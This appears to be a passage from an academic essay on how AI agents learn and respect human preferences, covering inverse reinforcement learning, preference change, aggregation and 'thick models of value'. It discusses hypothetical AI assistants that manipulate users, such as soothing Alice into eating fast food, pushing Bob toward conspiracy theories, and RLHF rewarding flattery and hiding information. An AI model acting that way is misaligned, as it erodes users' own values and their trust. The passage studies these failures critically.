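His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks vaccination will cut her risk from 20 to 5 per cent, and the sore arm costs her 2. Then

*V*(vaccinated) = −2 + (0.05 × −100) − (0.20 × −100) = −2 − 5 + 20 = 13

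If an agent watches her get the vaccine and concludes that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, it has mistaken *V* for *r*, and it might arrange a second dose that does nothing for her. An agent that knew why she wanted the vaccine would see that it was worth −2 to her if she was already immune. It might also think of other ways to protect her, such as warning her that a colleague was ill.

De Font-Reaulx blames the use of simple utility functions to represent values. A utility function can show that Miriam values vaccination and values avoiding flu, but not that she values vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. This matters less when outcomes describe complete histories, because the probabilities then represent the connection between vaccines and flu. But an agent watching people usually learns about small parts of the world, such as vaccines and cans of fish, where it is easy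 to confuse means with ends.

This goes too far as a criticism of inverse reinforcement learning in general. Standard methods give the learner a model of how actions lead to later states, so it could place the reward on being free of flu. But a single choice fits both explanations. If Miriam turned down the vaccine when she was already immune, the agent could tell them apart, just as Frank could once Suzie had her own concert tickets.

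People's reasons also help predict preferences they have never had a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron whom he has never met would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom. He can infer this without having seen the cousin run away from one, because the cousin probably wants to stay healthy. He thinks an agent could predict people's attitudes to unprecedented catastrophes in the same way.

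This works well for things people want as a means to something else, but the agent cannot use it to find where the chain of reasons ends. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. If an agent assumed that every chain ended in pleasure or pain, it would predict that the woman would accept the company's offer. Her chain ends with five people staying alive, and the agent would have to learn that from her.

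### Preferences that the agent can change

So far the agent's task has been to discover a fixed set of preferences, but people change their minds. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. A single utility function cannot determine what the assistant should do, because Alice has had two conflicting sets of preferences.

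The assistant may even have caused the change. Suppose it learned in training that people are more satisfied when it soothes their worries about their health than when it constantly encourages them to eat well. It will then soothe Alice until she eats fast food without guilt. She will be truly satisfied with her assistant, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues study such cases by letting the agent's actions affect both the world and the person's way of evaluating it. In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates being shown them at −100, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates them at 100. Suppose that leaving him alone is worth 0, and that the system acts three times:

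| Whose judgement counts | Showing him conspiracy theories three times | Leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |

Existing systems resemble different rows. A recommender system that maximises clicks counts Bob's judgement at each moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often has people compare answers after reading them, so it is closer to counting his judgement at the end. This rewards a model for winning people over by any means, including flattery and hiding information.

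Counting Bob's judgement at the start can preserve his mistakes, although it seems the safest option. If he already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him. If he later stops believing them, it will try to change him back. The same would happen with Hibbard's utility function if the people whose perspective it used never had a chance to revise their views.

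Following someone's original preferences can still lead an agent to change him. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it doesn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, as he originally prefers. But once he is a poet he will hate it, and an assistant that follows his original preferences will keep him writing in misery for the rest of his life.

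Derek wants to write poetry, though he knows that it may not make him happy. His ambition is therefore one of the values that the objection to utility functions relies on. If he still thought it worthwhile when he was unhappy, the assistant would have no reason to stop helping him. But his later self rejects the ambition, so the assistant cannot satisfy both selves.

Carroll and colleagues examine five further rules, and each has a drawback:

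- Plan only one step ahead, so that the agent has no reason to invest in changing anyone. It may still use clickbait, which gets attention now and disappoints people later.
- Judge each moment by the preferences the person would have had without the agent. This gives up on the agent helping her to improve them, and it can still lead to unwanted influence.
- Forbid the agent to affect her preferences at all. A tutor or therapist could hardly work under this rule.
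- Pick one set of preferences as the correct one. Somebody has to choose it, and Derek shows that following it may still change the person.
- Act only if every set of preferences she might come to have approves.

They propose the last rule themselves. Write *θ* for a way of evaluating things that the person could come to have. A plan passes if, for every *θ*,

expected value of the plan according to *θ* ≥ expected value of doing nothing according to *θ*

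Among the plans that pass, the agent chooses one that no other plan beats for one *θ* without doing worse for another. Language tutoring might pass easily, since a student could be glad of the lessons both before and after they change what she enjoys. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails because his original self objects. But any one possible self can block a plan by objecting, so the agent will often do nothing.

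Kanwal and Tran criticise the rule for this reason and point out that inaction always passes the test. Inaction does always satisfy the inequality, but the agent may do nothing only if no better plan passes. The rule is therefore less trivial than they suggest, though Carroll and colleagues agree that it can be impractically cautious.

More mathematics may not resolve the choice between these rules. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. For example, Bob might hate exercise until an assistant coaxes him into it, and be glad of it from then on. Most people would judge the two stories differently, so their judgement must depend on something besides how strongly Bob approves in each. They may care whether the assistant told him the truth, or whether he could have stopped.

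### What would a good assistant do?

Human helpers face the same problem and often manage well enough without a theory of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers should learn from this, and argue that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant rather than maximise the user's preferences.

When someone is buying groceries or planning a trip, she can usually say how much more she would pay for quality or how much longer she would travel for comfort, so a utility function based on her preferences for that task may serve her well. The difficulties grow when an assistant helps her for years with every part of her life. Her preferences in one situation may not carry over to another, they will change, and some of them may be incomplete.

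For example, she may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she is likely to be poor and moving to a country where she would be secure but have no political freedom. She may have a preferential gap here, like the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant would help her understand the choice and leave the decision to her, without pretending to know which option is better.

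A good assistant would also recognise that it might be wrong about what she wants. If a passing request conflicted with her lasting values, it would give priority to the values, and it would let them develop without manipulating her. It would also respect other people, so it might refuse if she asked it to harm someone. It could talk to the misinformed smoker about the risks instead of buying his cigarettes in silence or secretly deciding what he would want if he knew more.

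Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this but call it satisfying preferences. People who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, so their ratings are evidence about a standard rather than about what they want for their own lives.

A defender of utility functions could point out that a function can represent the good assistant's behaviour too. But a function can also represent the twitching robot's, and designers would have to decide how a good assistant behaves before they could write the right one. A more serious worry is that these standards resolve fewer disagreements than they seem to. People can agree that an assistant should let Alice's values develop without manipulating her, and still disagree about whether soothing her worries was manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they have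 no definitive list of standards, and think society should decide on them collectively.

### Acting for many people

When an agent acts for many people, designers could have it add up their utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that this idea rests on a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose everyone's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so do the agent's. Suppose also that everyone shares the same beliefs, and that the agent prefers one option to another whenever everybody else does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

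*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights *w*, and people's preferences can't settle them either, because the scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary.

An agent that counts people's values even when they bring no happiness can also favour people who are loved over people who are alone. Suppose the agent has one place on a training course, and two young women would each gain 10 units of utility from it. The first has a father who badly wants her to do well, so his utility would rise by 6 if she got the place. The second has no family. If the agent weights everyone's utility equally, the totals are 16 and 10, and it gives the place to the first woman.

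The agent could avoid this by counting only what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "welfare preferences", which concern a person's own welfare. The totals would then be 10 each. The agent would still consider the five strangers in the company's deal, because their own preference for staying alive counts. But it would give no weight to a wish that benefits nobody, such as the wish that a cave painting survive where no one will ever see it. A personal assistant can consider everything its user cares about, but a public agent may have to ignore some of what people care about in order to be fair.

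Adding up people's answers can also go wrong when they answered a different question from the one that matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can write out copyrighted stories. Most say yes, and the total may accurately reflect their enjoyment, but it does not show whether they would think the model acceptable once they had considered the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto here, and that people most exposed to a harm might have more say in judging it.

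### Representing people's reasons

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes changing how machines and institutions represent values. It argues that preferences mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fashions. A person who puts her career before her friends makes the same choices whether she loves the work or fears her parents' disapproval, so her choices alone don't reveal her reasons. Sen made a similar point when he distinguished sympathy from commitment.

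They grant that economists can filter out bad preferences, for example by ignoring choices made under the influence of addiction. But somebody has to decide what counts as addiction or as being fully informed, and a preference ranking does not contain the answer. They find written principles no better if nothing specifies how they fit together. A system told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, explain the ideas, or refuse.

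They instead propose "thick models of value", which record how values relate to one another, to people's reasons and to social practices. They describe in detail one method, which Oliver Klingefjord, one of the paper's authors, devised with colleagues. It treats a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing, and not merely as a means to something else.

The researchers asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when answering her. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might end up talking about whether the girl could consult mentors she trusts, or connect the choice to her own faith. Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one such value to another in that situation. The researchers combined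 these judgements into a network, the "moral graph", to find the values that participants collectively considered wisest. Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and its results fair, even if their own value was not selected.

This is encouraging evidence that people with opposed views can accept such a procedure. The method does not include training a model on the results, so the evidence does not show that doing so would improve the model's behaviour. A participant who believes that abortion is wrong might also feel that an interview about mentors and conscience had left out her main point. Edelman and colleagues want to filter out slogans, but somebody has to decide when a slogan expresses a sincere moral belief. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

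Kanwal and Tran similarly complain that *Full-Stack Alignment* is largely descriptive and offers no mechanism for training or controlling a system. They accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and they propose limits on how the systems do it. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. The agent tries to improve people's lives but may use only policies that stay within certain limits.

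One limit concerns conflict between the layers. Let *D*ₜ measure how strongly a person's layers disagree about what to do at time *t*. A policy is acceptable only if

*D*₀ + *γD*₁ + *γ*²*D*₂ + … ≤ *ε*

where *γ* sets how much later conflict counts and *ε* is the most conflict allowed in total. An assistant that keeps tempting Alice with fast food while she still wants to be healthy would soon exceed the limit. But it could also end the conflict by persuading her to stop caring about her health, and her layers would then agree.

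Another limit is that the person, looking back at the end, should not strongly wish things had gone differently. This protects Derek from a life of poetry that he hates. On its own, though, it has the same weakness as counting Bob's judgement at the end, because an agent can satisfy it by changing the person into someone who doesn't have that wish.

Kanwal and Tran therefore want the limits combined with others against manipulation and false beliefs. They offer their mathematics as a sketch rather than a finished theory. Within the limits, they want the agent to aim at a person's true experienced well-being, including both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of her preferences, but they leave much of this aim open. Flourishing and preference satisfaction can conflict for the woman whose assistant receives the company's offer.
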